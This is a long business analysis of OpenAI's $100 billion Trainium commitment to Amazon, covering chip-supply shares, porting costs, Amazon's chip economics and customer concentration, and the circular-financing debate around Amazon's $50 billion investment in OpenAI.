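| What is counted | Total | Nvidia's share | Trainium's share | Trainium's share of non-Nvidia chips |
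|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to arrive first | 9.75 GW | 51% | 21% | 42% |
| Signed agreements at full size | 21.75 GW | 60% | 9% | 23% |
| All current plans | 31.75 GW | 41% | 6% | 11% |

The first row may overstate Trainium's share because it counts all 2 gigawatts, and Amazon hasn't said when they will all be ready. If only one gigawatt arrives in that period, Trainium's share falls to 11% of the total and 27% of the non-Nvidia part. If the Nvidia systems announced in February are meant for Ohio, the total in the last row falls to 26.75 gigawatts and Trainium's share rises to 7.5%.

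If OpenAI pays the $100 billion evenly over eight years, it would pay about $60 billion before the end of 2030, or 8% of the $750 billion it expects to spend on computing.

Trainium does little to reduce OpenAI's long-term reliance on Nvidia. Without it, Nvidia's share of all current plans would be 44% instead of 41%. OpenAI's own chip and the AMD agreement are three to five times larger and would account for most of the reduction. Trainium could have a larger effect in the next few years, lowering Nvidia's share by 7 to 13 percentage points. It is also less likely to be delayed than OpenAI's own chip, because OpenAI has never deployed one.

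OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia is growing in absolute terms. Nearly all of the 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025 used Nvidia chips, and the February and Ohio arrangements together add up to 13 more. Nvidia is also the only supplier for OpenAI's largest campus, an unlikely choice if OpenAI were trying to leave Nvidia. Friar's account fits these facts better. She describes the other suppliers as a way to choose the best chip for each job and keep Nvidia's prices in check.

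### What the suppliers have in common

Using five chip families protects OpenAI from problems at any one designer. In 2024, for example, a design flaw delayed Nvidia's Blackwell chips by several months. A customer that also used other designers' chips could have kept expanding.

Using several chip suppliers offers much less protection from problems further up the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes accelerators for Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, as well as OpenAI's own. Voltgrid News identifies TSMC's 3-nanometer production, one of its most advanced processes, as the limit on Trainium supply. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would therefore disrupt the supply of every chip in the table at once.

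Memory supply is almost as concentrated. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and every large order in the table needs it except the Cerebras order, because Cerebras keeps its fast memory on the chip. OpenAI has tried to secure its own supply, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI deepens chip ambitions with Broadcom deal on custom accelerators* reports multi-year agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix. Those agreements should help with Jalapeño, but Amazon buys the memory for Trainium.

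Buying from several chip designers can still help OpenAI when factories are full. Each designer has its own allocation of TSMC's production, and a customer who buys only from Nvidia can get only part of Nvidia's allocation. By also using Trainium, OpenAI gets access to wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) that TSMC has reserved for Amazon. This can increase OpenAI's share of the world's chip supply, though it doesn't increase the total.

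### The cost of adding another chip family

Jon Peddie Research's *Why with 137 competitors already in the field would OpenAI go custom* describes OpenAI's collection of AI processors as a "zoo." For each new type of chip, engineers have to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on that chip, and adapt the software that spreads a model across many chips. They also have to check that the model's answers are as good as before, because chips round numbers differently. Then they tune the model for speed and repeat much of this work for the next model.

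Nvidia customers can skip much of this work because of CUDA, the software platform Nvidia has been building since 2006. Most AI researchers learned to program on CUDA, and most tools support it first. Engineers who spend a year making Trainium fast can't spend that year making OpenAI's much larger Nvidia fleet faster. If their work could have made 13 gigawatts of Nvidia chips 10% more productive, the gain would have been equivalent to adding 1.3 gigawatts, more than half of the Trainium commitment.

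Splitting the fleet also means OpenAI needs more spare capacity. If ChatGPT traffic surges after a product launch, spare Trainium chips can't help unless the model behind ChatGPT already runs on them, so each group of chips needs its own reserve. Suppose a company has one pool of interchangeable chips and keeps 10% spare for busy periods. If it divides the chips into four equal pools that can't share work, and demand for each pool varies independently, it needs about 20% spare for the same reliability. Spare chips in one pool can no longer absorb a peak in another, so the total reserve grows with the square root of the number of pools. On a 10-gigawatt fleet, the extra reserve would be about 1 gigawatt.

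OpenAI can keep less spare capacity by making its most popular models run on every type of chip, but that takes more porting than giving each type a few fixed jobs.

The reply is that inference on this scale easily justifies the effort. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers so it took control of hardware* argues that CUDA's maturity makes switching costs unavoidable in training, where researchers keep changing the code. Those costs matter much less in inference, because engineers can optimize a finished model once for a chip and then run it billions of times. The article also points out that the savings across hundreds of thousands of chips far exceed the cost of designing a custom one. Porting software is much cheaper than designing a chip, so the argument is even stronger for Trainium.

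By a rough estimate, a small price advantage would cover the cost of a large engineering team at OpenAI's scale. If the whole $100 billion pays for Trainium, OpenAI will spend an average of $12.5 billion a year on it. A team of 500 engineers costing $1 million each would add $500 million, or 4%. OpenAI would still save money if Trainium did the same work for just 4% less than Nvidia's chips. At 10% less, it would save about $1.4 billion a year, nearly three times the cost of the team. A startup renting 20 megawatts at the same price would pay $125 million a year. A team of 50 would add 40% to that, so the startup would need Trainium to be about 29% cheaper to break even.

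AI may also be making the work cheaper. OpenAI used its own models to speed up the design of Jalapeño, and Ho's interview with Lorica covers using AI to optimize kernels and whether CUDA still protects Nvidia. If models can write most of the code for a new chip, the work could take 100 engineers instead of 500. That would help every Nvidia rival and make OpenAI's threat to move its orders more credible.

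The reply's weak point is its assumption that the work stays the same for long. AWS added three generations of OpenAI's models between June and September 2026. If each model needs new kernels and weeks of tuning, it may run below full speed on the less familiar chips for much of its commercial life. The problem is smaller when successive models share most of their design, because engineers can reuse most of their code.

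OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip for the same job as Trainium. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) found that, on several leading open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. OpenAI invited them to run the tests, and they do not name Amazon among the makers whose chips they compared with Jalapeño. Still, the result makes it plausible that by 2028 OpenAI will have an inference chip that it prefers to Trainium and that its engineers know better. OpenAI would still have six years left on its contract with AWS, and good reason to keep using Trainium as long as it could not get enough of its own chips.

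## Amazon's case: a second large customer for its own chips

Amazon designs accelerators because it can make one for much less than Nvidia charges. The saving depends on volume because a new chip costs a great deal to design. Until February 2026, most of Trainium's volume came from one AI company, Anthropic. OpenAI's order added a second large customer and made the chip business less dependent on Anthropic. Amazon has since reported very fast growth in customer commitments, but its chip revenue is far smaller than those commitments, and OpenAI's 2 gigawatts won't start adding to it until 2027.

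### Why a cloud company designs chips

AWS's profit depends heavily on what its computers cost. When it buys a GPU, it pays for manufacturing plus the vendor's margin. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the product, has been around 75% in recent years. At that margin, a GPU that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. Amazon avoids much of the markup by designing Trainium itself and paying manufacturers to produce it, although the makers of its memory and other parts still earn margins. Xie and colleagues cite the saying of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, that "your margin is my opportunity," and think the "huge markups" of rival chip sellers give Amazon an opening.

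Jassy told investors in October 2026 that owning the chip gave AWS "structural cost advantages" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). In April, according to a machine-made summary of the earnings call on the site Belcourt, he said that Trainium would save tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year at scale. He also expected it to add several percentage points to the operating margin on inference, compared with running on other companies' chips. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, so even $20 billion would be a saving of nearly a tenth. But "at scale" probably means a larger fleet than Amazon has now, and the summary includes no calculation behind either estimate.

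Designing its own chips also gives a cloud company more control over supply. A company that buys all its AI chips from Nvidia has to accept Nvidia's delivery schedule and its choice of who gets scarce chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft began building AI chips to rely less on Nvidia and to fit the hardware to their own data centers. Amazon can order Trainium directly from its manufacturer, TSMC, and decide which customers get it, though TSMC's capacity limits the supply.

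The drawback is the fixed cost. Amazon has to pay engineers to design a chip and write its software whether it makes a thousand or a million. Suppose design and software cost $2 billion for one generation, each chip costs $5,000 to make, and a vendor charges $15,000 for an equivalent chip. These figures are illustrative, not Amazon's.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Full cost per chip | Saving on each chip against buying |
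|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | –$10,000 |
| 200,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| 500,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 million | $2,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| 1.5 million | $1,333 | $6,333 | $8,667 |

Amazon breaks even at 200,000 chips in this example. If one customer takes a million, the project saves $8 billion. A second customer who takes another 500,000 lowers the full cost per chip by only about 10%, but raises the total saving to $13 billion, because Amazon avoids paying the vendor's price for 500,000 more chips.

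The second customer also reduces the risk that Amazon spends $2 billion on a design and then has nobody to use it. If Amazon lost the larger of the two customers, it could still make 500,000 chips for $9,000 each, well below the vendor's price.

### From Annapurna Labs to Anthropic

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, in 2015, reportedly for about $350 million. The group first worked on Nitro, cards that handle networking and storage in place of a server's main processor. It then designed Graviton, a general-purpose CPU that AWS introduced in 2018. Its first AI chip, Inferentia, followed in 2019 and was only for inference. Fortune dates the first Trainium to 2020 and the announcement of Trainium2 to 2023. Trainium3 became available in December 2025.

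According to Amazon (2026), each of these steps began with a problem that customers brought to AWS, and its engineers design with data from real workloads instead of benchmarks. This account is flattering to Amazon, but it fits the order in which the chips appeared. It also means that the largest customers have a lot of influence on the design.

Trainium's largest customer has been Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor. AWS needed a leading AI lab at the time. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that AWS generated about 60% of Amazon's profits but was struggling to turn its strength in ordinary cloud computing into a lead in AI. Microsoft's Azure, then OpenAI's main cloud, was adding more new revenue each quarter than AWS.

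In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses to build and run its Claude models. Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* reported that Anthropic would be using a million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year. By March 2026 Claude was running on more than a million of them, according to the TechCrunch lab tour summarized by PoweredbyAI. Amazon had installed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by then, so Claude was using around 70% of them. Some of the chips running Claude may have been serving AWS customers through Bedrock, in which case Anthropic was supplying the model rather than renting those chips.

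Amazon gains more from this arrangement than rental income. Semafor pointed out in March 2025 that models trained on Trainium would probably run most efficiently on Amazon's hardware, which would in practice turn many of Anthropic's customers into AWS customers.

Anthropic has since pledged much more: over $100 billion on AWS over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). If Anthropic used all 5 gigawatts for ten years, $100 billion would come to $2 billion per gigawatt-year, less than a third of the simplest estimate for OpenAI ($6.25 billion). It is more likely that the $100 billion is a minimum and the 5 gigawatts a maximum. At OpenAI's estimated rate, $100 billion would pay for an average of 1.6 gigawatts over the ten years, so unless Anthropic spends well above its minimum, Amazon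 can count on demand much closer to 1.6 gigawatts than to 5.

In December 2025, just as Trainium3 arrived, Amazon moved its chip group, Annapurna, into a new organization under Peter DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive. DeSantis reports to Jassy rather than to Matt Garman, the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues say that Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account and trace the plan to sell chips outside AWS to this change. A chip team inside AWS exists to make AWS cheaper to run, and selling chips to competing data centers could hurt AWS. Separate accounts give the team a reason to look for other buyers.

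### What OpenAI added

Measured by annual spending, OpenAI's order is at least as important to Amazon as Anthropic's. It averages $12.5 billion a year if all the money goes to Trainium, while Anthropic's minimum averages $10 billion. Its size is also firmer, at about 2 gigawatts, compared with "up to" 5 gigawatts for Anthropic.

In 2025, potential buyers of Trainium capacity could see only one leading lab, Anthropic, using the chip at scale. Amazon owned part of Anthropic, so they could reasonably wonder whether the lab had chosen Trainium on its merits. OpenAI's decision should be more persuasive because it had spent years on Nvidia hardware and had less history with Amazon. But Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI on the same day as the Trainium commitment, which may raise similar doubts.

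OpenAI's engineers will also bring Amazon technical problems that Anthropic's may not have. If Amazon does design its chips around customers' workloads, working with a second lab that has different models should lead it to add features that many customers can use. Without a second lab, Trainium could suit Claude very well and other models less well. Trainium4 is probably too far along for OpenAI to have changed it much, since designing an advanced chip usually takes two years or more. OpenAI is more likely to influence the software and later chips.

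Semafor's argument about Anthropic also applies to OpenAI. If OpenAI tunes its models for Trainium, AWS can serve them to its own customers on its cheapest hardware and keep more of what those customers pay. Amazon said in February that Trainium2 was already running most of Bedrock's inference.

### Commitments and revenue

Amazon's announcements mix commitments, which are money customers have promised to spend, often over many years, with revenue, which Amazon has earned by providing the service. Amazon usually reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, which extends the latest pace of sales over a full year.

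| Date | Revenue run rate | Commitments and bookings |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Trainium2: "multi-billion-dollar", up 150% in a quarter | Trainium2 fully subscribed |
| February 2026 | Trainium and Graviton: over $10 billion | Trainium2 fully subscribed |
| April 2026 | Chips business: over $20 billion | Trainium: over $225 billion |
| July 2026 | Chips business: over $25 billion | Multi-gigawatt commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI |
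| October 2026 | Trainium and Graviton: over $25 billion | More than 20 times the level of a year earlier |

The April figures come from Belcourt's summary and are less certain than the rest. The July revenue figure comes from Amazon (2026) and the October one from Ehsan.

The figures in the revenue column are impressive, but they are weak evidence of Trainium's own sales because every figure since February also includes Graviton, which almost all of AWS's biggest customers use. "Chips business" may also be a wider category than "Trainium and Graviton", in which case some of the jump between February and April came from counting more products. Growth since July is hard to see. A business that doubles every year would grow from $25 billion in July to almost $30 billion in October, but the October figure was still "more than $25 billion", which may be an old minimum that Amazon repeated.

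The increase in commitments is larger, and a few contracts could explain most of it. If Trainium commitments were still about $225 billion in October and had grown exactly twentyfold, they would have been about $11 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's $100 billion alone could then account for nearly half of the increase. It is unclear whether the April total includes Anthropic's pledge. If it does, that pledge could account for a similar share, and the two labs would make up close to 90% of all Trainium commitments. Voltgrid News interprets Amazon's statement to mean that commitments for Graviton and Trainium each rose more than twentyfold, which would mean the growth was not limited to AI chips.

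Amazon also told investors that customers using Trainium and Graviton saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on the call covered by 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. At $25 billion a year, the chips bring in about $6.25 billion a quarter, so customers would have paid at least $8.25 billion without them and saved about 24%. This is close to the saving implied by Amazon's marketing, which advertises 30% to 40% better price-performance for Graviton, since a chip that is 30% better does the same work for 23% less. Amazon may therefore have calculated the $2 billion from its advertised advantage instead of measuring customers' bills.

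### The hypothetical $50 billion

Jassy has also said that the chip business would have sales of about $50 billion a year if it sold its chips on the market. Voltgrid News, citing the research firm TrendForce, notes that this figure includes sales to AWS itself. Much of the $50 billion would therefore be payments between parts of Amazon, which Amazon can't count as revenue in its group accounts.

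The number is about twice the actual run rate partly because revenue from a sale is counted at once, while rent is counted over several years. If Amazon could sell a chip for $15,000 or rent it out for $8,000 a year, a sale would add $15,000 to revenue immediately. Renting would add $8,000 in the first year and $40,000 over five years, out of which Amazon would have to pay for electricity, the building and networking. When most of a fleet is new, as Trainium's is, annual revenue from sales would be much larger than annual rent, even though renting brings in more over the life of the chip.

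Nvidia's data center business took in $89 billion in its latest quarter, Ehsan reports, or about $356 billion a year at that pace. Amazon's hypothetical $50 billion would be about 14% of that, enough to make it one of the largest suppliers of data center chips. TrendForce also relays a projection that the hypothetical figure will reach $100 billion by late 2027, which assumes that it keeps doubling.

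### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Jassy wrote in his April 2026 shareholder letter that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies. On 29 October he told investors that the sales would start in late 2027 and that he expected "a very significant business". Amazon hasn't said how much it will sell. Ehsan says it hasn't named a chip generation either, though Xie and colleagues expect Trainium3.

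Jassy told investors, much as in the example above, that selling chips brings in cash immediately, while renting them out can produce more revenue and cash over the five or six years a chip lasts. Immediate cash has become more attractive to Amazon. The company reported that its spending on property and equipment exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026.

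Selling racks also leaves the buyer to power, cool and connect them. This would help Amazon most if it had more chips than its data centers had the space and electricity to run. If chips are scarcer, every Trainium it sells is one that AWS can't rent out, which would be the more profitable use. Jassy said Amazon would review the balance "probably every year", so outside sales could stay small as long as AWS can rent out every chip it gets.

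Outside sales would make Trainium more credible to customers who are reluctant to depend on AWS, and would spread the design cost over more chips. Amazon first has to make Trainium work in data centers it didn't design. TrendForce reports that Amazon is testing the chips with several kinds of networking equipment from other companies.

### Dependence on a few customers

According to Voltgrid News, Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that most Trainium chips in AWS data centers still serve a handful of large customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, or run models for Bedrock. Amazon said on its October 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary, that only a few very large customers were using Trainium at scale and that broader use would come with Trainium3, which has now been available for a year.

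Amazon points to newer customers, and in July it named Uber, Pinterest and start-ups such as Poolside and TwelveLabs. Bloomberg adds Nasdaq. Amazon does not disclose the size of their orders, and Bloomberg reports that Amazon has been offering discounts and incentives. Even sizable orders from companies like these would be small compared with OpenAI's. A customer renting 10,000 chips at OpenAI's estimated price of $10,900 per chip per year would pay $109 million a year. Amazon would need about 115 such customers to match OpenAI's $12.5 billion.

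Bedrock gives Trainium a broader customer base than Anthropic and OpenAI alone. It has hundreds of thousands of customers, and many use Trainium without knowing it, because they choose a model and AWS chooses the chip. They don't have to port any software. But if most of them want Claude or GPT models, Amazon's indirect Trainium business depends on the same two labs as its direct business.

To win customers who run their own models, Amazon has to make switching to Trainium easier. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and Amazon has released a tool, TorchNeuron, that lets existing PyTorch code run on Trainium without a rewrite. On 23 November, Amazon agreed to buy software from the start-up Decart, one of the Trainium customers it had named in July, and to hire the team behind it. TrendForce puts the price at $7.5 billion, nearly four times the whole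 design budget in the example above. If that is right, software is a much larger part of the fixed cost than the example assumes, and Amazon needs more customers to pay for it.

The other worry is that the two labs could leave. OpenAI has its Jalapeño chip, Anthropic is developing a chip too, and Anthropic has also lined up at least $286 billion of capacity on Google's TPUs, according to the Bloomberg report. That is nearly three times its minimum commitment to AWS.

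Long contracts protect Amazon. Chips installed for OpenAI in 2027 should last until 2032 or 2033, and the eight-year term runs to about early 2034. Chips installed in 2029 would outlast the contract by a year at most. Amazon can therefore hope to recover the cost of this hardware from OpenAI even if OpenAI never orders again, as long as OpenAI can pay. The risk is in later generations of chips, because Amazon has to start designing a chip for 2030 well before it knows whether either lab will want it, and by then both may have good chips of their own. Corporate customers and outside buyers are therefore more important than their current spending suggests.

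### Amazon's Nvidia purchases

Amazon also remains a big Nvidia customer. Jassy said in late 2025 that AWS was buying "a lot of Nvidia" (CRN, *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*). AWS now plans to add 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028.

The 2 million GPUs would take up about 7 gigawatts if each drew 1,400 watts, like a Blackwell Ultra, and needed the same allowance for other equipment as before. Newer GPUs will probably draw more. OpenAI's 2 gigawatts and the most that Anthropic may take also add up to 7 gigawatts, but over a longer period. Amazon could well install more Nvidia capacity than Trainium capacity in those two years.

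Buying Nvidia GPUs as well as making Trainium fits Amazon's business, because AWS makes money by renting out what customers ask for, and many of them have years of software written for CUDA. Jassy often argues that "there is not one tool to rule the world", as he said about AI models in October. Amazon also can't get enough chips of any kind to meet demand, so turning down GPUs would mean turning down customers.

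Amazon's Nvidia purchases limit how much Trainium can improve AWS's margins. Amazon avoids Nvidia's markup only on the computing that customers are willing to move to Trainium, and it will still pay the full markup on 2 million GPUs unless Trainium has helped it negotiate a discount. OpenAI's order is valuable to Amazon partly because it commits a large block of demand to Trainium years in advance.

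## The critics' case: Amazon helped to pay for the order

Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion on the same day that OpenAI promised Amazon $100 billion. Critics of the AI boom call such deals circular financing. The older term is vendor financing, in which a supplier gives or lends money to its customer. If Amazon financed the 2-gigawatt order this way, the order is weaker evidence of Trainium's merits than it looks, because OpenAI may have accepted the chips to get Amazon's money.

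Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, observed that almost every article warning of an AI bust mentions circular deals. The economist Dean Baker criticizes Amazon's investment in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026), whose subtitle says that "paying customers to buy your stuff is not profitable". He argues that the investment helps a customer pay its AWS bills in two ways. The cash can go straight to the bills, and the backing of a huge, established company persuades other investors to put in more.

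Baker's example is Anthropic, but the argument fits OpenAI at least as well. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, according to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, and $50 billion into OpenAI. The $50 billion was 41% of a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion and raised $122 billion, a total reported by Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Nvidia put in another $30 billion, so two chip suppliers provided about two thirds of the money.

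The order of events also supports the critics' case. In November 2025, with no investment from Amazon, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS and chose Nvidia chips. Four months later Amazon offered $50 billion, and OpenAI chose Trainium. There are other explanations, since Trainium3 only became available in December and OpenAI had new agent products to run on AWS. But this is what one would expect if the money had changed OpenAI's choice of chips.

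### What tied the money to the contract

Amazon split the investment in two. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the day of the deal, it had to buy the first $15 billion of shares on 31 March. A separate letter committed it to buy another $35 billion at the same price, about $688 a share.

Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but two events would force it to. One was a milestone, which is blacked out in the published letter. If OpenAI reached it, Amazon would have five business days to buy the rest. The other was an initial public offering (IPO), in which OpenAI would sell shares on a stock market. Amazon would then have to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice or five business days after OpenAI published its registration statement, whichever came later. If neither event happened and Amazon didn't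 buy the shares, the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

Some commentators guessed that the secret milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. That is unlikely, because Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," as GeekWire reported.

GeekWire also found the clause that matters most to the critics, under which Amazon would no longer have to pay the remaining $35 billion if the companies' joint collaboration agreement ended. The companies signed that agreement on the same day, and it covers services that use OpenAI's models at Amazon and on AWS. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to keep working with Amazon until Amazon paid.

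This link depended on the agreement on OpenAI's models, though, and the Trainium commitment is in a separate cloud contract. OpenAI could in theory have fallen out with AWS over chips and still collected the $35 billion. But the letter also has a two-part payment condition, headed "Commercial Agreements", whose text is blacked out. It could well have required OpenAI to keep to the cloud contract, which would tie the money directly to Trainium.

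Amazon paid much sooner than it had to. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $21.3 billion after the end of June, but did not disclose which milestones, if any, had released the money. OpenAI had not gone public, and a milestone notice would normally have required the full $35 billion at once, so the two payments suggest that Amazon chose to buy the first part early. OpenAI may instead have reached the milestone, with Amazon having to wait for a regulator to approve some of the shares, a delay the letter allows for.

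Now that Amazon has paid the full amount, OpenAI could end the collaboration agreement without losing any of Amazon's money, at least under the published terms. Amazon gave up that leverage months before the first committed Trainium capacity is due. OpenAI's behavior from now on is therefore better evidence of its opinion of the chips than its decision to sign in February. But OpenAI also has the cash, which is enough to pay its average bill under the $100 billion expansion for four years.

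### Where the money goes

Suppose Amazon buys $10 billion of new OpenAI shares, and OpenAI spends the same $10 billion on AWS. AWS had an operating margin of about 39% in the second quarter of 2026, based on figures from VectorShift, so supplying $10 billion of computing would cost Amazon about $6.1 billion. The last row shows the result if new investors later pay 10% more for the same shares.

| Step | What Amazon records | What OpenAI records |
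|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys the shares | $10 billion less cash, $10 billion more in investments | $10 billion more cash and shareholders' equity, no revenue |
| OpenAI pays for computing | $10 billion of revenue | $10 billion of costs |
| AWS supplies the computing | $6.1 billion of costs | Nothing further |
| The share price rises 10% | $1 billion of other income, but no cash | Nothing |

Amazon would report $4.9 billion of profit before tax, even though it would have $6.1 billion less cash than when it started. It would also own shares it values at $11 billion. If OpenAI had raised the $10 billion from somebody else, Amazon would have made the same $3.9 billion of operating profit and kept it in cash. The accounting is proper because buying shares and selling computing are separate transactions, and Amazon's profit is real as long as the shares are worth what it paid.

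The item in the last row is already important to Amazon's results. Amazon's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that it values its OpenAI shares at cost and adjusts that value when a new transaction reveals a different price. It treats part of its Anthropic stake the same way, and gains on Anthropic made up about $17 billion of its $40 billion in pre-tax profit that quarter. Baker calculates that the Anthropic gains provided roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's latest funding round could produce a similar gain.

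The actual deal is slower than the example. The table below assumes that the eight years began in February 2026, that capacity grows evenly over three years from 2027, and that OpenAI pays in proportion to the capacity it has. It treats contract years as calendar years and leaves out the $38 billion contract from November 2025.

| Year | Amazon pays OpenAI | OpenAI pays Amazon | Amazon's running total |
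|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | $0 | –$50 billion |
| 2027 | $0 | $3.0 billion | –$47.0 billion |
| 2028 | $0 | $9.1 billion | –$37.9 billion |
| 2029 | $0 | $15.2 billion | –$22.7 billion |
| 2030 | $0 | $18.2 billion | –$4.5 billion |
| 2031 to 2033 | $0 | $54.5 billion | +$50 billion |

On this schedule, Amazon would not get its $50 billion back from OpenAI until early 2031, not counting the cost of chips, buildings and electricity. If OpenAI paid evenly from the day it signed, Amazon would get the money back about a year earlier.

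### How Nvidia and AMD pay their customers

OpenAI has made similar arrangements with other chip suppliers. In September 2025, Nvidia planned to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI to help it build data centers, which OpenAI would fill with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report that Smith quotes. Nvidia ended up buying $30 billion of shares in the same funding round as Amazon. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's map of the industry's circular deals, records a $105 billion guarantee that Nvidia signed for OpenAI in August 2026. Nvidia's stakes in its customers were worth $99 billion by late July, up from about $7 billion a year earlier.

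Amazon invested more in OpenAI per gigawatt than Nvidia did. It invested $50 billion alongside an order for 2 gigawatts, or $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia invested $30 billion alongside plans for 5 gigawatts, or $6 billion per gigawatt. The comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, which also gained the right to distribute Frontier and access to OpenAI's models for its own products. It also leaves out Nvidia's later guarantee. Still, critics who think Nvidia is buying its customers have at least as much reason to think so of Amazon.

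In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. This is close to a discount, because OpenAI gets something valuable for each block of chips it takes. Amazon's investment was less closely tied to use, at least in the published terms, since OpenAI received all the money before it had used any of the committed capacity. Amazon also got shares in OpenAI for its money, while AMD is giving its own shares away almost for free.

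Under its newer deal with Anthropic, Amazon agreed to make up to $20 billion available in stages as AWS delivers computing capacity, according to the 10-Q. Anthropic can draw the money in exchange for notes that convert into shares, or for common stock after an IPO. This is much closer to a supplier financing each delivery than anything in the public part of the OpenAI deal.

Critics usually point to the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to young phone companies that bought their equipment. Many of those customers went bankrupt and never repaid the loans. Amazon bought shares instead of lending, so OpenAI doesn't have to repay the money, and the investment is less likely to bankrupt it than a loan would be. But if OpenAI did go bankrupt, shareholders like Amazon would get nothing until its lenders had been paid in full.

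### Whether OpenAI can pay

Vendor financing is most dangerous when the customer can't pay without it. OpenAI could not have paid its bills in 2025 without outside investors. It spent $34 billion that year, including about $19 billion on research and development, and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures that Stan relays.

Its revenue has grown quickly since then. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, put it at nearly $70 billion a year in October 2026. In July it was just over $40 billion a year. Growth of about 70% in less than three months would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

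At that level of revenue, OpenAI could afford its two AWS contracts, which average about $18 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of $70 billion. But it has also promised to make other purchases, including an extra $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and it expects to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. Even if it took in $70 billion in 2026 and grew 40% a year, its total revenue over the five years would barely cover that, with nothing left for salaries or marketing. OpenAI has been growing much faster than 40%, so the plan is possible, but it still needs investors until its revenue covers its spending.

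An IPO would be the most obvious way to raise the money. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June, with a target valuation of up to $1 trillion and a possible debut in September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026). The September debut didn't happen. By October, Dina reports, Altman wanted to "get our feet under us" before going public, and OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

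OpenAI raised less than it was seeking. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the amount as $11 billion on 6 November, and six days later 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion. Investors still valued OpenAI at almost 50% more than they had earlier in the year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only its suppliers will fund it. But $15 billion would pay for only about five weeks of computing at the average rate in OpenAI's plan, so the company will have to return to investors many times or go public.

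### What Amazon stands to lose

AWS's backlog, the money customers have committed by contract for services it has yet to provide, rose from $364 billion in March 2026 to $578 billion in September. OpenAI's two contracts total $138 billion, or 24% of the September figure, though their actual share is slightly lower because OpenAI has already used some of the first contract. The February expansion alone is 17%.

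Anthropic's commitment makes the concentration worse. Herrera reports that Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036, regardless of how much it uses. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic could account for up to 43% of the backlog. Both lose money or have only recently grown large, both depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI, and Amazon owns shares in both. A slump in AI could therefore put the backlog at risk and reduce the value of Amazon's investments at the same time.

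OpenAI accounts for a smaller share of AWS's current sales. Even the two contracts' combined average of $18 billion a year would be about a tenth of AWS's annualized third-quarter sales of $184 billion. Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026). If it does, OpenAI's share would fall to about 5% by late 2028. However, Jassy's forecast depends partly on the two labs paying what they have promised.

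The investment has also tightened Amazon's cash position. The company's headline cash shortfall of $42.4 billion for the year to September 2026 counts only spending on property and equipment, so it excludes the $50 billion for OpenAI, all of which Amazon paid that year. Including it brings the shortfall to about $92 billion.

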